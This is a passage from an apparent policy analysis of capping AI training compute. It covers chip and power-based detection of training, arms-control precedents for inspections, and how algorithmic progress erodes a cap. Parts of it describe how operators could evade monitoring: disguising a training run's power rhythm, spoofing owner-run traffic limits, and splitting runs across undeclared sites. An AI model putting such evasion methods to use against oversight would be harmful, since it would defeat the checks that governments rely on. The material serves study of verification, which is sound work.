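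The technical layers could provide more precise evidence. For example, a network tap could record the data entering and leaving a group of chips, and a trusted cluster could rerun random samples of the work. If *n* samples of equal size all match the declaration, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 3/*n* of the work was falsely declared. At a data centre with 100,000 H100s, they would need about 770 samples a month to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP at that confidence, and 7,700 to rule out one of 10²³. A computer could run these checks automatically, but the figures assume that falsely declared work always fails the test when sampled.

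*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is fairly optimistic about the long run, with a plausible answer to every technical problem it identifies, but it expects violators to be able to get around the technical layers until substantial progress is made on them. It also considers only work that takes thousands of chips several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 10²⁵ operations, so even if all six layers worked as intended, they might not catch a run just above MIRI's cap.

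### Limits on the links between chips

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical on chips that are supposed to run existing models (inference). Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights. During inference, each group of chips that holds a copy of the model can work almost independently. Limiting the data traffic between groups would therefore obstruct training but have little effect on inference.

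Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested limits on the data rate between machines, using four chips divided between two machines. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images came closest to being mistaken for training, with peaks of 700 kilobytes per second. A limit of one megabyte per second made training impractically slow but let all the inference tasks through, except when the machines first loaded a model.

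They also tried a training method that exchanges adjustments only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but each exchange still sent up to 200 megabytes per second and was easy to detect.

The experiment shows that the basic idea works on a small scale with ordinary training, but not that the limit would hold against a dishonest owner. The monitoring software ran on the owner's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". They think engineers could install such software within weeks as a voluntary measure to build confidence. Hardware that enforced the limit against the owner's wishes would take longer, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates versions built into the chips as speculative.

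Traffic limits also work better for a high cap than a low one, because they don't restrict training inside a group of chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use a group of 72 chips in one of their calculations. If these were H100s, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in five to six months without sending any data outside the group, but would need more than 40 years to reach 10²⁶.

### Telling training from inference

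A cap on training leaves inference unrestricted, so inspectors must be able to recognise training. Several groups made progress on this in 2026. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* used measurements from the chips to teach a program to recognise training. The data covered more than 100 hours and included 59 training jobs that the researchers had disguised as something else.

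An owner might falsify measurements that come from inside the chip, so others have measured electricity from outside it. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 930 five-second samples. A program sorted them into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Training was particularly easy to recognise when the chip updated the weights.

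Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for signs of training in a whole building's power use. Chips that train a model together repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. In simulations, a meter that took two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

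Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only one worked, and it could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to get an equally good model by 93–267%, so a violator would need roughly two to four times as many chips.

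Even a low rate of false alarms creates work for inspectors. If they monitored 1,000 data centres and judged each one once a day, a rate of 0.1% would produce about one false alarm a day. That seems manageable if an alarm leads to a closer look, but dangerous if governments treat each one as proof of cheating. The results also come from simulated buildings, and real data centres may be less regular.

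#### Reinforcement learning

All these methods work best when training and inference look different, but reinforcement learning makes them more alike. In this form of post-training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can make up most of the computation.

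Generating attempts during training affects both the size of a run and the chance of detecting it. A model performs about two operations per weight for each token it generates and six for each token it trains on. If it generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, generation accounts for 20 of every 26 operations, and a cap that counted only the training part would miss more than three-quarters of the computing. Under MIRI's post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP, a developer could then use more than 4 × 10²³ in total. An agreement can close this gap by counting the generated attempts as training, but inspectors must then distinguish them from answers to customers, even though the chips perform the same calculations for both.

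Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that, for this reason, traffic limits may be ineffective against reinforcement learning. A method that looks for a building-wide rhythm will probably work poorly too, since the chips that generate attempts don't have to run in sync.

Methods that examine the weights are more promising. Shavit suggests that chips could save fingerprints of the weights during inference as well as during training. If a chip were only running an approved model, the fingerprints would keep matching that model. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so the fingerprints would soon match no approved version. Scher lists restricting chips to approved models as one way to verify limits on research. But these methods depend on the secure chips and network taps that are still under development. They would also miss data that an approved model generates for training another model later,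 because the approved model's weights stay the same.

### Runs spread over several sites

A cap on each training run applies wherever the chips are, but inspectors who look at one site at a time may see only a small part of a run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month would take about 25 clusters of the largest size that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. The draft forbids such a run even when it is split across clusters, but someone would have to notice that the clusters were working together.

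Training a single model across distant sites is still at an early stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is well below MIRI's cap. The same paper warns that software for detecting training becomes less accurate when a run is divided among several cloud companies.

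If the chips are registered, inspectors can detect a training run spread over several sites by treating all the world's chips as one stock and sampling from it. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could detect runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. By the same formula, detecting runs of 10²⁴ FLOP among 20 million H100s would take about 1,500 inspectors, which an international agency could afford. But sampling can't cover chips that are missing from the register, so spreading a run over several sites is a serious problem mainly when the sites are also undeclared.

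### How long the missing technology would take

A government that only wants to cap training compute at its own companies already has useful tools. Cloud companies record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes these records as ready for regulators to use, although they don't cover chips that a developer owns and operates itself. Rival states need evidence that the other side cannot falsify, and the technology for providing it is the least mature.

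The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a meter inside the chip that counts operations, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have one. If work began at the end of 2026, such meters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. H100s already contain counters that might be used in the meantime, but Nvidia designed them to help programmers find faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

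Experts disagree about whether verification hardware will work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that the most optimistic experts expected it to be in large-scale production within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. These estimates are for verification between states, where the hardware must withstand governments that have the time and equipment to take chips apart.

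Physical inspection needs no new technology. MIRI's plan would begin with inspectors who have continuous access to the chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors cannot tell what a site is doing, its operator can cut the power to all the chips at once. They expect this to be enough for declared sites. Inspection would mean letting foreign inspectors into the data centres where companies and armed forces keep some of their most valuable secrets.

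## Would rival states accept the inspections a cap needs?

MIRI's plan would begin by giving foreign inspectors continuous access to American and Chinese AI chips. Rival states rarely accept inspections this intrusive, and they rarely agree to limit arms at all. This is odd, because when two states both arm, they often end up much poorer and no safer. World military spending was about $2.7 trillion in 2016, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019).

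### Why access endangers the state that grants it

Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse to let inspectors go wherever they like because the inspectors would learn more than whether the state is complying. An officer who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. Fear that the other side will cheat in secret is the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree to limit arms, but they think it is incomplete, since a state could remove that fear by giving inspectors free access.

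In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while another monitors it. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the other state still detects it with probability *τ*. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, cheating does not pay as long as

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

*S* is the reward for keeping the deal, which a state that cheats loses if the other side finds out. *G* is the advantage of having the new weapon over being caught and punished. The bracket is the chance that the cheating is discovered, and in this model a successful attempt always is. The larger *G* is, the larger *τ* has to be, so deterring cheating takes a minimum amount of monitoring.

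There is also a maximum level of access, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would gain more by attacking, or by arming against the weaknesses it has seen, than by keeping the agreement. If inspectors need a 70% chance of detecting an attempt to break the agreement, but the most access the other side can safely give them provides only a 50% chance, no deal is possible, even if both sides want one.

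A low compute cap makes this harder because inspectors have to look for smaller clusters in more buildings. A belief that one forbidden model could decide the contest between the two states also makes it harder, because it makes *G* very large.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s did not need inspectors because spies could watch shipyards from outside. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, which Britain refused to accept. Its Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know.

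In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that concealed his weapons programmes and protected his life. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that the weapons programmes were continuing, but Iraq had suspended them by 1996. A government that kept inspectors out of a military data centre would invite the same suspicion, whatever its reason.

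The United States and the Soviet Union solved the problem in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed intrusive inspections at a single missile factory, using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing technical details of the others.

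Coe and Vaynman draw their cases from arms races that account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off clearly matters, but it may not be the main obstacle. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, put more weight on how useful a weapon is. Most states have given up chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept their far more destructive ones, and Lamberth and Scharre think this is because nuclear weapons are so much more valuable. On that view, better inspections would not persuade governments to accept a cap on something they considered decisive.

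### Missile silos, fermenters and data centres

Some technologies are easier to inspect safely than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more other secrets an inspector might learn.

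The first two rows of the table follow their ratings, as does the third. The last is a judgement based on their definitions.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | High | Low | Treaties, at first without inspectors |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | Low | High | A ban with serious verification problems |
| Plants that make fissile material | Low | Low | Intrusive inspections that states accept |
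| Large AI data centres | High for the building, low for the work inside | High | No agreement to judge by |

Missiles did not belong in the top row in the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this overlap was a large part of why the 1964 freeze on delivery vehicles failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos, and space rockets had become larger and were launched from well-known sites. The difference was visible from orbit, so the United States stopped asking for inspectors.

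Inspections of nuclear plants are the most encouraging precedent for AI, since inspectors have to go inside the plants to learn what they are making. States agreed to this because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they were worried only about nuclear secrets.

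Data centres lack that isolation. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks, notes that the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. He places large clusters between silos and biotechnology, because they are at least big industrial installations that need a lot of power and cooling. Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about AI in general, and expect attempts to limit military AI to fail because it combines low distinguishability with high integration. However, they did not rate data centres, since their list excludes components such as microprocessors.

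Their forecast is less damaging to a compute cap than it looks, because it assumes that inspectors must separate military AI from civilian AI. A cap forbids any training run above a certain size, regardless of who does it or why. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s, which could not tell civilian vehicle production from military. They could have banned all motor vehicles, and spies could have checked compliance, but the ban would have done great harm to the civilian economy. A cap on all large training runs likewise simplifies what inspectors must check but burdens civilian developers.

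Inspections could still expose other secrets. One response would be to exempt military sites. The nuclear deal with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. This exemption made more sense for uranium than it would for chips. A country needs large, visible plants to make the material for a bomb, but a large military data centre exempt from inspection could train a forbidden model by itself.

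### Three inspections or seven

Even if both sides allow some access, they have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the Americans asked for seven.

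Daley notes that no expert had calculated either number. Suppose, for example, that there are 20 suspicious tremors in a year and four of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random, three visits have a 51% chance of finding at least one test and seven have an 85% chance. No expert could have calculated how many visits were enough, because that also depends on a government's judgment of whether a 51% risk of exposure would deter its rival and how much harm a few undetected tests would do.

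The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They never settled on a number of inspections, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

Opponents of a nuclear test ban had a real technical argument. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though how well this would work depended on the rock, the construction and any other traces the test left. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification to show how politicians used this uncertainty. Opponents assumed that the method would work and treated any remaining risk as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test and the consequences of being caught.

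A compute cap could easily lead to the same argument. The 620 chip inspections a month calculated earlier for Shavit's scheme would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run, but nothing in the scheme makes 90% the right standard. A senator or general who opposed the agreement could ask for 99%, which takes twice as many inspections, and then ask about chips missing from the register.

### When better monitoring reveals more

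New technology could ease the trade-off by letting states verify more while intruding less. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains when this works. If a state can watch its rival from outside, as with a satellite, the agreement exposes nothing the state could not already see. Equipment installed inside the rival's territory is safe for the host only if the host has "demonstrable control" over it, meaning that the host can limit what it records and confirm that it records nothing else. A camera built to take only blurred pictures might qualify. But the monitoring state may have to reveal how its equipment works to prove that it is harmless.

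Daley argues that AI makes it harder to find data that is harmless to share. Regular reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements to work out when the next model is due. The host must also consider what future AI systems might extract from data its rival has stored.

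He describes a vicious circle. A state that fears such analysis provides less data, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. The rival's domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the first state more fearful. A better detector can therefore make agreement less likely.

His remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates the answer to the agreed question from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The missile-factory sensor of 1987 is a good physical example. For a compute cap, the ideal device would report only whether a run stayed below the limit. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that a full system would withstand a hostile government. He accepts that some leakage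 is unavoidable, since no agreement can stop intelligence agencies from combining the monitoring data with what they already know.

### Warning instead of a cap

In the agreement Daley examines, the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would not cap the size of models, but failing to declare such a run would be a violation. Companies would keep records that they could not secretly alter, and a joint secretariat would compare these with the register of chips and ask to visit suspicious sites.

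A state would be less tempted to cheat on Daley's agreement than on a cap. It could do a large run openly under the agreement, so hiding the run would gain it only secrecy, whereas under a cap it has to hide the run to do it at all. This makes *G* smaller in Coe and Vaynman's terms, so weaker monitoring may be enough.

A cap on computing power would save some inspection work, but inspectors would still have to search for undeclared training runs. They would need to find each run before the developer finishes it and copies the weights, because a later discovery would come too late to warn anyone. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a quick procedure for challenging a suspicious site.

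Mutual warning does very little to replace limits on weights and know-how, since it allows every model that a cap would forbid. It could still keep each side from racing against a rival project that doesn't exist, and give governments some months to prepare if one does.

### What the leader and the laggard stand to gain

A state that is ahead may not accept even inspections that only provide warning. Daley thinks both sides might want such warning if they expect any lead to be temporary. But if a large enough lead could become permanent, he sees no reason for the leader to agree, because it would be alerting its rival to the need to catch up. Cold War treaties rested partly on each side's ability to destroy the other, whatever the other did. An AI treaty would lack that basis if one side expected to win the race outright.

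The state that is behind has a different worry, which is that a cap could keep it behind. Whether it would depends largely on what the cap counts. If one country has ten million H100s and its rival has one million, a freeze on the number of chips preserves that ten-to-one ratio. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per training run would let both countries train models of the same size, which should appeal to the rival. But such a run occupies about 39,000 chips for a month, so the leader could do about 250 at once and the rival about 25. The leader would also have far more chips for running its models and for experiments on better methods.

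Japan accepted this kind of lower rank in 1922, when the Washington treaty allowed it three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. It left the treaty system in the 1930s. Coe and Vaynman attribute its departure to political changes in Japan, so the ratio was perhaps not the whole reason, but it gave Japanese opponents of the treaty an obvious grievance.

Some American proposals would offer China a similar arrangement. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests that the United States could maintain a "fixed, favorable compute advantage" by tying the quality of the chips it sells to China to the quality of China's own. A May 2026 opinion piece in Townhall, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, gives some sign of how Beijing might receive such offers. When its writer mentioned to a Chinese counterpart that the United States and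 the Soviet Union had gradually built up nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein start from the same difficulty. They argue that China will not agree to slow down if the agreement leaves it permanently in second place, so they want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The threat is meant to make refusing worse for China than a slowdown on both sides. The most obvious way to apply such pressure would be to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

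The threat to restrict China's chip supply can only work if China expects the United States to carry it out after a refusal and drop it after an agreement. The threat also makes inspections more dangerous for China, because inspectors who count its chips would learn where its supply is weakest, and the United States could use this to restrict that supply more effectively later. So even if the threat makes China want a deal, it may also make China less willing to open its data centres.

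Some on the American side are suspicious too. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, argues that China gains if everyone else slows down while China tries to speed up. It also argues that counting and capping suited weapons but does not suit a general-purpose technology like AI. The first objection is mostly an argument for strict verification, because if inspectors could catch a Chinese violation early, the United States could resume training before it lost much ground.

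### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began with an agreement that required no inspectors. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can verify this promise, but each has good reasons of its own to keep it. The accord does not limit how large a model either country may train.

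Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May 2026 with AI on the agenda, alongside trade, Taiwan and Iran. According to Townhall, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said two dangers deserved the leaders' attention: the use of powerful AI as a weapon and AI that escapes control. A compute cap mainly targets the second danger. Because that danger threatens both countries, even the one ahead in AI has a motive to accept limits.

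MacCarthy, in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, suggests that a dialogue could start by exchanging information about the risks of AI and ways to assess them, without expecting an agreement. Daley proposes that experts from both countries test monitoring equipment together before their governments commit to a position. He cites as a precedent a group of scientists who spent twenty years developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions. Many of those methods ended up in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but he does not think AI allows that much time.

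## How fast do better methods weaken a fixed cap, and would the cap slow them?

Even if the United States and China agreed on a cap and on inspections to enforce it, they would have to keep lowering the cap as training methods improved. Estimates of how fast it would have to fall range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The cap might also slow the improvement, since researchers test new methods by training models.

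### How fast methods improve

The most familiar estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which most people round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a range of two- to sixfold a year. An earlier study of image recognition found a halving every nine months.

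The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end before developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Ho, Denain and colleagues included such models in a later estimate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), they combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability and assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

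*k* is how much a model gains from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta used one recipe for each generation, so the differences within a generation should come from compute alone. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

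The result depends heavily on which Llama models *k* is taken from. Using Llama 2 implies a 4-fold fall each year, while using Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold fall. With statistical error included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

Their scale can also be used to estimate how fast models would improve if compute stopped growing. GPT-5 scores about 1.05 units above GPT-4. Better methods alone add about 0.3 units a year, so a gain of that size would take three and a half years at constant compute, with an uncertainty range of two to ten years. With compute growing as well, the best models have gained 0.55 units a year, and at that rate the same gain takes just under two years. On these figures, a freeze on compute would slow progress by a little less than half.

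MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much higher rate by measuring how quickly developers need less training compute to match a capability that another developer has already reached. For a given score on an index of ten benchmarks, it tracks the least training compute that any model has used to reach that score, and it treats the rate at which this minimum falls as the rate of progress. Among models from 2023 to 2025, the median rate across twelve scores was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores was close to 60-fold.

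The individual slopes ranged from 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold a year. The lowest came from two models released five weeks apart, and MIRI gave it no weight. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic blamed the high average on models such as Grok 3, whose developers were thought to have made up for poor methods with enormous compute. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median unchanged. The critic accepted this but still considered the method unreliable, because its results vary so widely and seem to depend on choices that should matter little. The critic also thought the method overestimates the speed of catch-up, partly because later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks and often use more compute when they answer. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek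 model to fall about 13-fold over the following year. MIRI expected 20-fold, with an 80% chance of between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Developers who are catching up have advantages that the leader lacked: they know the goal is achievable, they may have read how the leader did it, and they can train on the leader's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the larger model's training compute. If everyone obeyed a cap, these advantages would help developers reach only the levels that somebody had reached before the cap began. To go further, they would need better methods without a stronger model to learn from, and the rates of 3 or 6 are probably a better guide to that progress. A cap set below the compute of existing models, like MIRI's, would therefore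 weaken quickly until developers reached today's frontier, and more slowly after that.

None of these figures is solid. After reviewing them, Epoch AI offers a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and describes the evidence as shoddy. One problem is that compute and methods improved over the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that progress might be up to nine times slower than the 2024 study estimated. Agreement between studies can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates, with halving times of six to eight months, measure different things. Two measure the cost of training, and the third measures the cost of running a model, which has fallen mostly because of distillation.

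*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (February 2026) attributes much less progress to better methods. It reports that methods shared by all developers improved efficiency only 7.5-fold, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. Some developers also needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, which suggests that the best know-how spreads slowly. If so, a cap would weaken fastest for the developers who are already ahead.

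### What the rate does to a cap

Let *D* be the FLOP that a dangerous model would take with today's methods, *C* the cap, and *r* the factor by which the necessary compute falls each year. A developer can train the dangerous model lawfully after

log(*D*/*C*) / log(*r*) years

The table applies this to the estimates. A cap has weakened by a factor of 100 when the largest training run it allows produces a model that would have needed 100 times as much compute on the day the cap took effect.

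| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Years to lose a factor of 10 | Years to lose a factor of 100 | Where a cap of 10²⁴ must be after two years to stay equally strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10²² |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 × 10²¹ |
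| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

Even at the lowest of these rates, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² in about four years. A run of that size takes four H100s for a month. Under MIRI's draft, anyone can keep 16 H100s without monitoring, so governments would have to lower that chip limit too. If methods improved until a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible, according to *The Closing Window* (2026).

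A higher cap avoids the problem of tiny clusters for longer, but better methods would bring dangerous models under it sooner. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP could fall a hundredfold and still be at 10²⁵, where a month-long run takes thousands of chips. But suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁸ FLOP today. If the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, Aguirre's original cap would permit that model after about two years, while MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ would block it for more than eight, provided governments could enforce it. At 16-fold a year, MIRI's cap would block it for a little over three years.

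The halt that MIRI wants could last decades, and no schedule of reductions in the cap could keep up with better methods for that long. If methods improved 3-fold a year for twenty years, the cap would have to fall by a factor of 3.5 billion, to less than one H100 can do in a second. Progress would surely slow well before then, but nobody knows when. This is one reason MIRI's plan also restricts research.

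### How much compute researchers need to find better methods

Peter Barnett of MIRI examined whether a cap would itself help slow the development of better methods. His paper *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. He chose these open-weight models because they were among the best of their time and their developers had described the training in detail.

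For each innovation, he went back to the paper that introduced it, estimated the compute used to train every model in that paper, and added the figures up. This included models that the researchers had trained only to see what happened when they removed a component. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, where the paper gave it. A few examples show how much the innovations differ:

| Innovation | Purpose | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Speed of the hardware, in H100s |
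|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | The network design of most leading models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Divides a model's data among many chips | Negligible | 51 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step of the transformer | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Show how to divide compute between a larger model and more data | 10²³ | Not given |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Teaches a model to predict several words ahead | 4 × 10²³ | Not given |

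The transformer took little computation to develop. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips of the time, and a single H100 at half speed could repeat all their published experiments in about a day. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors did not have to train a model to prove that they worked. Some of the nine still needed many chips for a short test.

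Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under various caps. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

His limits on FLOP apply to everything a researcher computes in a given period, so they are stricter than a cap of the same size on each training run. None of the 36 innovations took more than 4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, so MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per run would not have blocked any of them. Of the 36, 24 took less than 10²² FLOP, the level below which MIRI's draft doesn't require approval.

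The limit on unmonitored chips would have blocked a few more. Barnett found the hardware speed for 23 innovations, 15 of which would have fitted on 16 H100s. But the other eight are nearly all ways of training large models on many chips, which would be of little use to someone with only 16.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work on the same idea, many later tests at larger scale, post-training, and whatever companies such as OpenAI have kept secret. Researchers as a whole therefore used more compute than he could count. But they had little reason to save compute. Under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for improvements that take little compute to test.

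A cap might have more effect in the future. The compute used for the experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware will equal about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels may slow progress. But the trend reflects how much compute researchers chose to use as chips became plentiful, which may be more than they needed.

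### Why the largest gains came from large runs

Barnett counts each innovation once, however much it improved the models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to measure how much each one contributed. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much extra compute it needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the transformer itself, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7, so the improvements' effects partly overlapped.

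The group then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older networks they replaced, at several sizes. An LSTM reads text one word at a time, while a transformer can process a whole passage at once during training. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer needed about a sixth as much compute as an LSTM to reach the same performance. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed one twenty-sixth as much. If the gap kept widening at that rate, switching to transformers reduced the compute needed for a typical notable training run in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, by a factor of 352.

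The Chinchilla scaling laws, another improvement whose benefit grew with scale, corrected developers' practice of making models too large and training them on too little text. This mistake wasted almost no compute in small runs, but correcting it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels.

Together the two changes account for an efficiency gain of about 1,300 times, out of a total of 3,360 times. Such gains multiply, so the MIT group compares them on a logarithmic scale, where the two changes make up 88% of the total. The first version of the work, summarised in MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extrapolated to runs of 2 × 10²³ FLOP and put the share at 91%.

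These percentages are extrapolated from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has. The MIT group also took its figures for some innovations from other papers and did not test better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han compared advances in model design since GPT-2 with advances in open datasets over the same years. On a naive reading, which they warn against, their result implies that better data produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. If data mattered that much, the MIT group's two innovations explain a smaller share of overall progress.

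A smaller experiment at the University of Chicago supports the idea that some methods need scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained models of two sizes with nanoGPT, a simple program for training models like GPT-2. Three improvements expected to work at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. One was FlashAttention, another helps keep training stable, and the third gives the model each word's position. Methods expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about as good as before.

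Even the larger model in the experiment had only about 165 million weights, so the experiment could show that these methods stop doing harm but not that they become valuable. For evidence of their value, Sanderson and colleagues relied on published results, which suggest that the transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 20 to 50 soon after its invention. They conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping it. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), team member Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to methods that depend on scale.

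### What a capped developer could still gain

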